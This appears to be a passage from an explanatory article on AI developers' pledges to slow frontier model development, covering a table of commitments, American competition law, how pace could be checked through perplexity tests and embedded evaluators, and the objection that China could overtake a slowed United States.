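| Embedded evaluators | At work in Anthropic; OpenAI has signed agreements |
| Publication of losses | Done by OpenAI and Anthropic |
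| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | Under way until January |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models for capability research | Promised, as an experiment |
| Safety teams and outside auditors at six companies | Promised by 31 December |
| Legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and powers to block models | Proposed by Amodei |
| Common limits based partly on perplexity | Proposed by OpenAI, with no number |
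| Agreement with China on pace | Proposed by Amodei |

So far, every measure that slows a developer has been one company's decision about its own models, and no two companies have adopted a common limit. Investors don't seem to expect the companies to sacrifice much. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait, though one day's trading in a volatile share is weak evidence.

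### Competition law, checking and China

AI developers that agree to hold back better models may break American competition law, which forbids companies from agreeing to restrict what they supply. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A law that imposes the same wait on every developer would avoid the problem. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan, each developer would adopt the common limits individually. This may be legally safer than a contract, but any developer could later drop the limits on its own.

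A second difficulty is checking whether developers keep to an agreed pace. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI and Anthropic each measure perplexity on different code, and OpenAI's is its own unpublished code, so their scores aren't comparable. A published common test would help only briefly, because developers could train on it and raise their scores without improving their models. Evaluators embedded in the companies could instead run the same secret test on every company's models. Kaplan's post mentions such evaluators, but neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that comparisons between companies can wait, because the change between one company's successive models matters more at first. Measuring that change would be enough to detect a company speeding up, but not to hold two rivals to the same limit.

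Of the objections to slowing down, Amodei concedes the one about China most openly. He wrote in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. In his second essay, he answers that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways. He supports three bills in Congress that would help do this. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

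Whether this works depends on how much time safety needs. The proposed waits would achieve a delay of about one to five months, which could plausibly fit inside the American lead, but the lead is too short for the many years that Lifland considers necessary. He hopes that an immediate American pause would show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.
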